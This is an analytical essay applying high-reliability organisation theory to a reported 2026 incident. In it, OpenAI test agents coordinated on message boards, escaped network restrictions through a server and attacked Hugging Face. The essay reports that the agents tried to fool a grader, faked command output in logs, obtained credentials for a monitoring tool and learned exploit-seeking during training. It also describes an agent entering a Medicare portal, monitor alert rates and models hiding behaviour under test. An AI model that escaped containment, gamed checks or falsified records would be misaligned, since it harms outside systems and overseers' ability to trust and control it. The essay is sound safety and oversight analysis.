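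*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. It describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

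OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to find solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues give a different account of their motive. According to them, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. The agents believed that an automatic grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents would have gained nothing by succeeding. The companion post also gives this explanation. On this account, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

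The two investigations' findings about the logs also seem to conflict. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small trials. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. The logs may have accurately recorded false output, or the investigators may have examined different records. A safety team would need to know which, because false information in the logs would make its monitors less reliable.

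Wijk and colleagues could not establish why people let the test continue. The agreed period began on 26 June, so it covered the June alert, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions were about the agents and the test. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were out of scope, and the company could redact non-public information. Several OpenAI researchers said after the incident that the models had been making improvised message boards since at least May, but this does not show how many people knew in May.

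Wijk and colleagues also had so much material that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model was one of the two involved in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, which somewhat weakens the evidence about the agents. The account of what staff knew has a more basic weakness, since it rests almost entirely on what OpenAI has chosen to publish.

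Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the instructions OpenAI gave the agents are not fully public. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw. European law may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the relevant duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal research only.

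### How the three predictions fare

High-reliability theory predicts that warnings get lost where teams lack a shared understanding of the system, which fits the record fairly well. OpenAI writes that behaviour like this does not always match its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists in alignment, security and training. A security engineer who saw the message board might think of a misused server. An alignment researcher might think of a model that was learning to get round its restrictions, and would have had a reason to object when the tests restarted. The July response dealt with the misuse of the server but not with what the model was learning.

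But the theory assumes that somebody has an accurate picture to share, and it is not clear that anyone did. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. Perhaps the May team found the message board curious rather than dangerous. If so, everyone could have been told about it without understanding what it meant.

The prediction about redundant channels is harder to test. OpenAI had several chances to notice the hazard and noticed it at least twice, so the failure came afterwards, as it did between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. OpenAI hasn't published how many channels the May team and the on-call staff had for reaching the leaders, or whether anyone used them, and an investigator would need both facts to test the prediction properly.

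OpenAI claims that if its current reasoning monitors had been running as an extra warning channel, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI has since improved these monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how they would perform against a new kind of misbehaviour. An alert also has to persuade whoever receives it, and the one on 27 June did not.

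A shared cause could also have silenced some of OpenAI's alarms. Sabin reports that agents inside OpenAI's systems were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. There is no sign that the agents used these to switch anything off, but an alarm is not a fully independent safeguard if the agents it monitors can obtain its credentials.

Nothing OpenAI has published shows a failure of deference to expertise, in which a senior person overruled someone who knew better. On 27 June the people closest to the alert gave the advice, which is roughly what the theory recommends. They may have been experts on networks but not on how models behave, or they may have known a good deal about both and still been wrong. They could see their own part of the situation clearly, but may not have known about dangers outside it. Evidence that somebody understood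 the danger, argued for stopping and lost the argument would support the theory. No such evidence is public, but that does not count for much because OpenAI has released so little about what its staff said to one another.

### Was it a communication problem at all?

One could explain the whole intrusion by poor security design, without mentioning communication. OpenAI was testing agents for their ability to break into computers, and it put them next to a server with internet access. It gave many of them the same credentials and let them see traces of one another's activity. OpenAI blocked their direct access to the internet, but this did little good because they could go through the server instead. Some of the flaws they exploited were previously unknown, but a design that depended on one program having no undiscovered flaws was fragile anyway. OpenAI now says that each protection should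 have independent backups.

This may be the most important explanation of the intrusion. It accounts for how the agents got out, but not for why OpenAI kept using the design after a team had seen it fail. Someone with the evidence from late May would have had a good reason to change the design, so poor design and poor communication made each other worse.

Training is another explanation. OpenAI found that during a training run for the research model mainly responsible for the intrusion, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, especially when their proper tools did not work. The training sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI had also trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and secret exchanges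 of data between agents became more common as training went on.

The test then gave these agents a strong reason to cheat. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents may have discussed unsolved tasks more partly because they spent longer on tasks they could not finish.

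The Next Web considers the finding about training more uncomfortable than anything about security. The finding also makes the late-May sighting more important, because OpenAI began the training runs for its new research models in May and June, while agents could use the message board. If OpenAI had acted on that sighting, it might have given the model fewer chances to learn the habit, as well as closing a hole in the network. By July, the hole was much easier to fix than the model. This is an inference from the dates, though, and nobody has published an experiment that trains the same model without the board.

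California's explanation is that OpenAI put its own progress ahead of safety. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. These are different faults, because staff can ignore only a sign they have recognised, whereas missing one may be an honest mistake. The complaint also says OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, its own alert came first.

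Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, which it said every major AI lab had identified. Both are positions in a lawsuit that no court has yet decided.

The published facts are consistent with pressure to keep testing. On-call staff let a test continue after seeing it go wrong, and the tests restarted the day after the repairs. But staff who felt no pressure might have done the same if they thought the problem was small. After the intrusion, OpenAI accepted much longer delays to its research, so it could presumably have accepted stopping one test in June. That doesn't show whether the people on call felt free to stop it. Vaughan and Kroll disagree about the Challenger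 launch in much the same way, even though investigators there had thousands of internal documents.

Being used to models cheating may have mattered more than pressure. AI researchers have known for years that models cheat on tests, and OpenAI says dealing with this takes constant effort. An on-call engineer who had seen many agents cheat could easily have taken the message board for another example, which would be normalisation of deviance in Vaughan's sense. According to Smalley, the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, and many of those cases came before July, a single alert would have been harder to pick out, but the company would also have had less excuse for being surprised.

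Judging the June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts the on-call staff received that month and how many turned out to be harmless. Their notes from 27 June would help even more, particularly if they recorded why they thought the test could continue. Such records may eventually come out in the lawsuit.

### Would better communication have been enough?

If somebody at OpenAI had put all the information together on 6 July, they would have known that agents had been getting onto the internet since May, that the agents passed their methods to one another and had taken over a server, and that a model about to go back into testing had trained under those conditions. It is hard to imagine that person restarting the tests the next day without at least monitoring the agents' reasoning. But it is easy to be confident about this in hindsight, and each piece of information would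 have arrived mixed in with many others that led nowhere.

Even a well-informed person might have chosen the wrong remedy. In early July OpenAI took the problem seriously and fixed every flaw it knew about, but within two days agents were back on the internet through other flaws. If better communication had only led OpenAI to make those repairs in late May or June, it would probably have delayed the intrusion without preventing it. After 20 July OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research containers and, at first, blocked all their outgoing connections. If it had done that before 7 July, the agents would have lost the route they used.

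Improving communication alone has limited value, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a warning has a 30% chance of reaching someone with the authority to stop a test, who then has a 50% chance of seeing how serious it is and, if they do, a 40% chance of choosing a remedy that works. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance that the warning prevents the accident. If the company raises only the first figure, to 95%, the result is 19%, which is still low. Raising the other two to 80% as well brings it to about 61%.

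OpenAI's plan to centralise its incident response should mainly improve the first figure, and perhaps the second if it brings the right specialists together. The third depends on how well engineers can contain a model that keeps trying new ways out, and how quickly they can stop it. In July, with executives following the response closely, OpenAI took about a day to get from the alert to blocking ExploitGym. It did not shut down the known work involving that family of models until 23 July, and on 29 July staff found one more version still running. A warning one day before the Hugging Face break-in would have left very little time for delay.

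## How do AI labs differ from flight decks and reactor control rooms?

OpenAI rebuilt its internal server in early July 2026, and within two days its agents had found another way onto the internet. The crews and operators the Berkeley group observed seldom faced a hazard that changed so fast. AI labs differ from those organisations in several other ways that either make warnings more likely to get lost, as high-reliability theory predicts, or make the theory's remedies harder to use.

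### Building new systems

The Berkeley researchers mostly watched people run finished machines, while a lab spends much of its effort building the next one. Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, thinks this difference slows learning. In *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), which he describes as rough notes, he points out that reactors, air traffic control, carriers and hospitals all repeatedly attempt roughly the same thing, and that a mistake usually causes an accident quickly. A landing crew finds out within seconds whether it set the cables correctly, but a lab may not see the effects of a training decision for months, by which time it has made hundreds of others.

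Because AI labs get feedback slowly, they have less reason to copy habits that crews learned through repetition. But slow feedback is no reason to doubt the prediction that warnings get lost between people who don't understand one another's work. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing didn't keep its description of MCAS, a flight-control system, up to date with the design, so this kind of loss happens in development as well as in operations.

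Labs also do more routine operational work than the contrast suggests. Their staff keep test machines running, hand out credentials and answer alerts at weekends. The on-call responders who investigated OpenAI's message board in June were doing this kind of work, and the unwatched machine in the weekend test would worry anyone who runs a data centre. The theory should fit this part of a lab best, because the tasks recur and mistakes show up fairly soon.

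### Hazards that nobody has listed

Reactor engineers work from long lists of possible failures and estimate how likely each one is. These lists are only useful to people who know what is on them. A federal study in 1975 found that small coolant leaks contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most. Four years later, the operators at Three Mile Island did not recognise that their reactor had a small leak.

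AI developers have no comparable list, because some of a model's abilities become apparent only during or after training. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, and says that each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that nobody can set a meaningful figure like that for AI, because researchers lack accident data and well-defined failure modes, and because the systems keep changing.

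This weakens the theory's claim that warnings will get through when colleagues share an understanding of the system, since they may all share one that was accurate for the previous model. But it strengthens the argument for reporting small oddities, because a tester who sees a model do something strange may be the first person to have seen it, whereas a reactor operator can often look up an unusual reading.

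### Jobs that keep changing

An aircraft carrier loses half its officers every year, but the jobs stay the same, so a new sailor can practise an established one. In an AI lab, the job itself may disappear. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

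Moving those engineers a month after the Hugging Face intrusion may well have been the right decision. But they presumably knew about small problems in the systems they left, and colleagues who used to ask them questions had to find somebody else. Many informal routes for warnings consist of one person who knows whom to call, so frequent reorganisation strengthens the prediction that warnings get lost where there is only one route. It also makes drills less useful, except for the few roles that survive any reorganisation, such as the person who can stop a test at night.

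Unlike sailors, AI specialists can leave. Kroll and colleagues point out that competition for AI developers lets leading experts choose companies they think take safety seriously. A manager who fears losing a specialist may listen to them whatever their rank, so the prediction about rank probably applies somewhat less in a lab than in the Navy. If the specialist leaves, however, the company loses their knowledge.

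### Secrets between colleagues

AI labs have good reasons to keep some information from their own staff. Anyone who copied a model's weights would have the model, and rivals would like to know how the company trained it. An evaluator who discovers that a model can help someone make a weapon should not circulate the instructions among colleagues. But high-reliability theory holds that safety depends on staff having overlapping knowledge and on many people hearing about hazards, and secrecy reduces both.

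In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was using a system called "information tenting". SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, only people formally "read in" to a project could see or discuss it, and even senior staff could not talk freely across projects. The Decoder's *openai is ramping up security* gives the example of o1, codenamed Strawberry, whose developers could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. City AM says the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Such restrictions could plausibly keep a warning from reaching the people who need it, but these reports are not evidence that this happened at OpenAI.

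AsiaOne describes almost the opposite problem at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company's practices said it kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls, and that the repository does not contain model weights.

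Both descriptions could be accurate, since they may refer to different projects or years. If both ever applied to the same project, though, OpenAI had the worst combination. An engineer could read the code, which might be enough for a spy, but could not ask the people who wrote it whether something looked dangerous. Somebody trying to understand a hazard usually needs to have that conversation.

AI labs have reason to worry about spying. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. AsiaOne reported that the complexity of OpenAI's code may once have deterred some thieves, but that AI agents can now search that much material. The same tools could help an honest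 engineer find a forgotten warning, but a lab that makes its records easier to search for safety reasons also makes them easier for a thief to search.

When a lab restricts a report, the protection it loses depends on whom it leaves out. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and only one knows a fact that contradicts its risk assessment. If the company sends the full assessment to 200 employees chosen at random, that person has a 10% chance of receiving it. Including at least one reader from every team that runs tests or machines could greatly raise that chance without adding readers.

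Anthropic promises to share its full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, but it shares the unredacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals, with all full-time staff. Sharing the roadmap more widely makes sense because many of those goals require several departments to work together.

Under the theory, secrecy makes warnings more likely to be lost, because it leaves people with fewer routes for passing them on and a poorer understanding of other teams' work. It also makes deference to expertise harder, since the person who knows most about a problem may not be allowed to hear about it.

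### How nuclear and military organisations handle secrecy

The wartime atomic bomb project kept its sites ignorant of one another's work, and the physicist Richard Feynman later described how this nearly caused an accident at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Workers there were purifying uranium without knowing how the bomb worked. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and they thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. They did not know that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction in water. A physicist visiting from Los Alamos, where the bomb was being designed, saw workers handling uranium in solution and realised the danger.

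The Army was reluctant to explain the physics to the people at Oak Ridge. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Feynman to reply that the laboratory could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there knew the physics. The Army gave way, and Oak Ridge's engineers learned how neutrons behave in water. They needed to know this for their own safety, but they did not need the design of the bomb.

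Intelligence agencies routinely make a similar compromise by writing some reports in two parts, one of which gives the warning but leaves out how the agency obtained it, so that people with less clearance can read it. A lab's evaluators could likewise tell the deployment team that a model keeps looking for ways round network restrictions, without describing the methods that worked. The engineer who has to fix the restrictions would still need those details.

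American agencies, however, have not found a lasting balance between sharing and secrecy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the official commission of inquiry urged them to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share". In 2010 the army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables copied from a widely shared network, and the State Department cut off that network's access to its cables.

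The US Navy's reactor programme has done better at combining secrecy with frank internal discussion, because it directs most of its secrecy at outsiders. Its designs are classified, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board praised the programme for encouraging its own people to report bad news and minority opinions. A lab that fears its own employees cannot be completely open with them, and neither can the Navy, because it has also had spies.

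Civil nuclear regulators separate safety information from security information. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes plants' reports of equipment failures but restricts details of their defences against attack to people with a need to know. AI labs would find this separation harder because the same event often involves both safety and security. Engineers can learn what to fix from an account of how an agent escaped a test environment, but an attacker may be able to use the same account to break in.

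### Agents that write the records

On a carrier it is easy to tell the crew from the equipment. In an AI lab it is harder, because an AI agent is equipment that also does a colleague's work, such as writing code, running tests and reporting results. Anthropic says people increasingly rely on its models to write high-stakes code. It suggests in its roadmap that by early 2027 AI may be able to automate the work of large teams of top researchers in some fields, including AI.

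Agents can be very good at finding hazards. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with people who had tried to do the same for a reward. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests lasted weeks or months.

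Staff can easily check this kind of finding by trying the attack again. It is much harder to check an agent's report that it looked for a problem and found none, or that it did what it was asked. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had faked the output of some commands. People also falsify records, as did the Merseyside fire crews who telephoned a site but never visited it. Aviation gets more honest reports by promising not to punish most people who make them. Such a promise has little effect on an agent whose habits come from training, so a lab has to find out what kinds of report its training rewarded.

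A model may also hide unsafe behaviour during a test, a problem that Navaie thinks engineers in high-reliability fields largely do not face. A faulty valve can give a false reading, but inspection does not make it work better. This weakens deference to expertise, because the agent that ran a test may have more information than anyone else about what happened, yet the lab can't rely on its account without checking it.

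AI labs also differ in the volume of their records. The agents in the Hugging Face incident posted more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need almost 15 working weeks to read them all. Labs therefore use AI to read what AI has written. Under a plan it calls "eyes on everything", Anthropic aims by January 2027 to have central records of all its critical development work, with AI checking them for worrying behaviour by people or models.

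Given access to the transcripts, the network log and the staff rota, such a system could put together in minutes the three facts that nobody connected in the weekend test. But people would still have to check its alerts. Suppose a lab has 100,000 agent runs a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and a monitor catches 9 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would receive about 1,009 alerts a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, that is 168 hours of work, or an eight-hour day for 21 people. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the work to about 18 hours.

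Agents make redundant channels much easier to add, but many of those channels may fail together. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may share that agent's mistaken assumptions. Anthropic's new monitor, for example, would also have classified a real system as simulated. It helps to have records that the agent cannot alter. Anthropic now digitally signs the text passing between its internal systems, as part of work to confirm which model produced it. This guards against forged text but does not verify that what a model wrote was true.

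A central record of everything would also be very valuable to a thief. Anthropic will have to decide which people and which AI systems may search it.

### Telling people outside the company

Nuclear plants rarely compete for the same customers, and a regulator requires them to report incidents. An American plant must phone the regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of many lesser events, and a written report normally follows within 60 days. AI labs compete for customers, staff and investors. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. Kroll and colleagues argue that nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and finance changed when companies recognised that their survival depended on safety, and that technology companies have recognised this unevenly at best.

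Competition makes companies less likely to build an extra route for warnings outside the company, but it does not weaken the prediction that such a route would keep some warnings from being lost. The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows what happens when a company has to improvise. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was researching the cost of public health care when it entered restricted parts of a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health scheme. The dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's account.

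| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model got into the site | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI found the activity while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 11 September | Somebody at the agency read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity | 89 |
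| 22 September | The agency first asked OpenAI for details | 96 |

OpenAI took about two-thirds of the 84 days to notice the breach, so a faster reporting rule could have removed only the remaining third. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The nuclear rules avoid this problem by requiring a quick telephone call first and a full report later. While OpenAI waited, the agency also didn't know about a flaw that somebody else could have used.

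The email then went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI had a more direct route, since Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, and it isn't clear whether Altman knew of it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays on the Australian side in Canberra as well.

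The two sides also disagree about what happened. OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says it also wrote files to an internal server. Novaknown reports that investigators were still examining that claim in September, and that neither side had found evidence of access to patient records. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable".

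OpenAI's legal duties would not necessarily have led it to call Canberra earlier. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new rules, including those in California and the European Union. Under those rules, companies report incidents to Californian and European authorities, not to Canberra. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had warned more than 100 outside organisations about misbehaving agents.

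In the same week as those warnings, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety group. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Some of the material reportedly concerned OpenAI's infrastructure design, but the public does not know exactly what they shared or with whom. Nolan quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who says Californian law protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press.

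OpenAI may have been justified, since a description of its infrastructure could help an attacker. Even so, colleagues who do not know the details may decide it is safer to tell outsiders nothing. One of the three says he had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, so his job had included talking to outsiders about hazards. OpenAI's November arrangements for embedded assessors offer an approved alternative, with a secure on-site workplace and agreed periods before publication. An employee can use that route only if the assessors are looking at the right subject.

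### Does high-reliability practice transfer?

Kroll and colleagues don't think AI is so different from older machines that researchers must invent safety from scratch. Older machines surprise their makers too. On a space shuttle mission in 2008, for example, a crack turned one electronic component into another kind, and the control modules then read the same sensors differently. Kroll and colleagues look for hazards in whole systems, so they think earlier lessons still apply when a component is new.

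Their best example is site reliability engineering, the discipline behind the error budget. Large internet services are complicated and change constantly, yet they seldom fail for long. Some of the discipline's founders informally interviewed Google staff who had worked in safety-critical industries, and found four habits in common: rehearsing disasters, studying failures afterwards, automating routine work and making decisions in a structured way.

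The example answers the objection that HRO practice suits only technology that hardly changes, but not Arnold's objection about feedback. Engineers know within minutes when a website has gone down, but a lab has no such signal when a model has learned to behave well only under observation. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that safety engineers, who try to avoid defined losses entirely, would not accept a budget for failure.

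Arnold still expects labs to benefit from parts of the theory, namely tracking failures, auditing their own practices and resisting oversimplification. He is less sure about deference to expertise, because the people who are best at designing AI may not be good at thinking about how it could go wrong. He suspects labs could learn more from the people who design new aircraft than from those who fly them. Others in the debate have suggested learning from companies that make computer chips or self-driving cars, which also build something new in stages and employ large teams to look for faults before release.

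The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Kroll and colleagues are most convincing about why organisations ignore hazards, and the events at OpenAI resemble those that led to the Challenger disaster. Arnold mainly doubts whether practices that work on a flight deck would work in research. A lab could ignore warnings for the same reasons NASA did and still need different remedies.

It may also need them sooner than it can change its culture. Arnold cites a hospital group that reported cutting its serious safety events to zero over nine years. He finds the zero hard to believe, but he later used the group's figures as a rough minimum for how long such a change takes. One hospital group is not enough to establish a minimum, and labs might change faster because they are younger and used to changing quickly. Still, a lab that started in 2022, when Arnold wrote his post, and took nine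 years would finish in 2031.

Individual rules can change much faster than a safety culture can. OpenAI set up its new route for reporting misbehaving models less than two months after it discovered the Hugging Face intrusion. But Kroll and colleagues warn that managers cannot install a safety culture like an operating system. Employees will probably take much longer to start routinely using that route to report small oddities that may turn out to mean nothing.

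## Which remedies have been tested, and would they work in a lab?

A lab can adopt a new rule in weeks, but most of the available rules are unproven. Researchers have measured patient outcomes after hospitals introduced structured handovers or surgical checklists. Reasonable arguments and some instructive history support hazard logs, safety cases, central incident response and outside reviewers, but nobody has tested them in trials. Each remedy also addresses only some of the ways a warning can fail: nobody has all the facts, the records disagree, the warning arrives too late, or the person who hears it does not understand what it means.

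### Handing over a patient

Residents, who are doctors in training, hand their patients to a colleague at the end of a shift. I-PASS gives the handover conversation a fixed order. The doctor going home describes how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The doctor coming on then repeats the main points in their own words, so both can catch a misunderstanding before they part.

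In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They counted errors for six months, gave the hospitals six months to introduce the programme, and then counted again in the same season. The study covered 10,740 admissions. Nurses searched the patients' records for possible errors, and two doctors who did not know which period an incident came from decided whether it was an error and whether it had done harm.

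| Per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% fewer |
| Harm that staff could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% less |
| Harm that staff could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

Preventable harm fell by about one event for every 70 admissions. Unpreventable harm, which better handovers should not affect, hardly changed, so it is less likely that the hospitals had healthier patients in the second period. The residents also returned their daily error reports at the same rate. Handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4.

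The study had no control group, so errors might have been falling anyway. A single outside event is an unlikely explanation because the hospitals started in three waves. Three of the nine hospitals saw no significant improvement, and medication errors did not fall. The programme also included a two-hour workshop, role play, senior doctors who watched handovers and a publicity campaign, so it is impossible to tell how much the fixed order contributed by itself.

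Later work is less clear about whether patients benefit. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that written handovers were still better 18 months after the change, but readmissions and complications had not fallen significantly. Those outcomes have many causes besides poor handovers, so the result does not contradict the larger study, but it does not replicate that study's success either.

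Many hospitals struggle to sustain the handoff habit. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which an electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* questions whether I-PASS would last among experienced doctors, which is relevant to labs with many senior specialists.

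For the tester with the notebook, the most useful step would be the last one. If the tester had briefed the deployment team's manager in person, and the manager had replied that the model was therefore safe to leave working overnight, the tester would have objected at once, because the model did best when it had ten hours. This mainly addresses misunderstanding, though it also keeps details from getting lost between two people. It wouldn't help people who never hand anything to each other, such as the evaluator and the firewall engineer in the weekend test.

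Hospital staff hand over when a shift ends, but findings in a lab have no obvious handover point, so a lab would have to set some, such as when a test finishes or when a new copy of the model replaces the one that testers examined. On-call shifts are the closest equivalent to hospital shifts. If each on-call shift at OpenAI had explained its unresolved alerts to the next, the leaders who handled the July outage might have heard about the message board, although OpenAI has not said how its shifts hand over.

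Labs could test the new handover without waiting for accidents. They could pick 50 findings at random, list the conditions attached to each, and ask the last person who received the finding to state them. If teams adopted the handover in different months, as the hospitals did, labs could also check whether recipients stated more of the conditions correctly after each team started.

### Checklists and paper compliance

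The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items on topics including anaesthesia, infection and teamwork. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after a varied group of hospitals introduced the checklist, and found a very large improvement. Atul Gawande, the senior author, called the results "startling", according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*. By then, four countries had already set up national programmes.

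A much bigger test took place in Ontario, which required hospitals to report publicly from July 2010 how often they used a surgical safety checklist. In a single month that spring, 37 hospitals started using one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with a similar number afterwards.

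| | Complications before | Complications after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 11.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.71% | 0.65% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The checklist may still have helped a little. The data are compatible with anything from about a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more, but not with the drop of nearly half found in the 2009 study.

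One explanation is that many hospitals adopted the checklist only on paper. Nearly all the large community hospitals later reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. MDedge's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* carries a line above its text calling such perfect compliance unlikely. A coordinator, often a nurse, typically recorded whether the team had completed the list, but that record does not show whether anyone stopped to listen. Urbach and colleagues note that the other studies that found benefits as large as those reported in 2009 had combined checklists with team training or a broader safety programme.

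But this explanation is only partly convincing. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had used a special programme or training to introduce the checklist, and hospitals that adopted it early, perhaps because they were keener, did no better than the rest. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, since about 60% went home without a hospital stay, but deaths after emergency surgery did not fall significantly either. The 2009 study may have exaggerated the benefit, because it too lacked a comparison group and its staff knew they were taking part in something new. Nobody watched Ontario's surgical teams closely enough to establish which explanation is right. Either way, a completion rate near 100% is poor evidence that a checklist works.

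Before the weekend test, a checklist could have required somebody to try to reach an outside address from the test machine and to name the person on watch each night. Such a checklist is most useful when records no longer match the facts. If the evaluator, the engineer and the operations manager had been required to go through it together, they might also have pooled what each of them knew.

A lab's checklist would need to ask for an observation under each item, such as the time and result of a connection attempt, because anyone can tick "network isolated" after reading a closed ticket. Managers would also have to sit in on some of the checks and avoid setting completion targets, because these could produce the same shortcuts as the monthly quotas in Merseyside's fire stations. Even a well-used checklist covers only hazards that somebody has already thought of.

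### What goes in a hazard log?

The table shows one possible format for a hazard log entry, filled in for the stray connection that the tester mentioned only in a notebook and a chat message.

| Field | Purpose | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Number, date and author | Lets other records refer to this one | H-0147, opened 14 May by the tester |
| Hazard | Describes a state that somebody can change before it does harm | The model under test can reach a software server outside the exercise |
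| Evidence | Keeps the result and its conditions together | 2 of 40 two-hour attempts, using the copy of 9 May; transcripts attached |
| Unknowns | Keeps a gap from looking like good news | Whether the server can reach the internet; whether later copies of the model behave the same way |
| Possible harm | Explains to other teams why this matters | The model gets onto the internet and attacks a real system |
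| Severity and likelihood | Helps decide what to deal with first | Severe; likelihood unknown |
| Owner | Makes one person responsible for following up | A named infrastructure engineer, with a named deputy |
| Temporary safeguard | Covers the time until the repair | No unattended network tests; the head of evaluation enforces this |
| Action and deadline | Turns concern into work | Cut the test machines off from the server by 18 May |
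| Who relies on this | Identifies people to tell when the entry changes | The capability report's author; the team planning overnight use |
| Status and closing condition | Keeps people from closing the entry too early | Open until a second engineer tries to reach the server from a test machine and fails |

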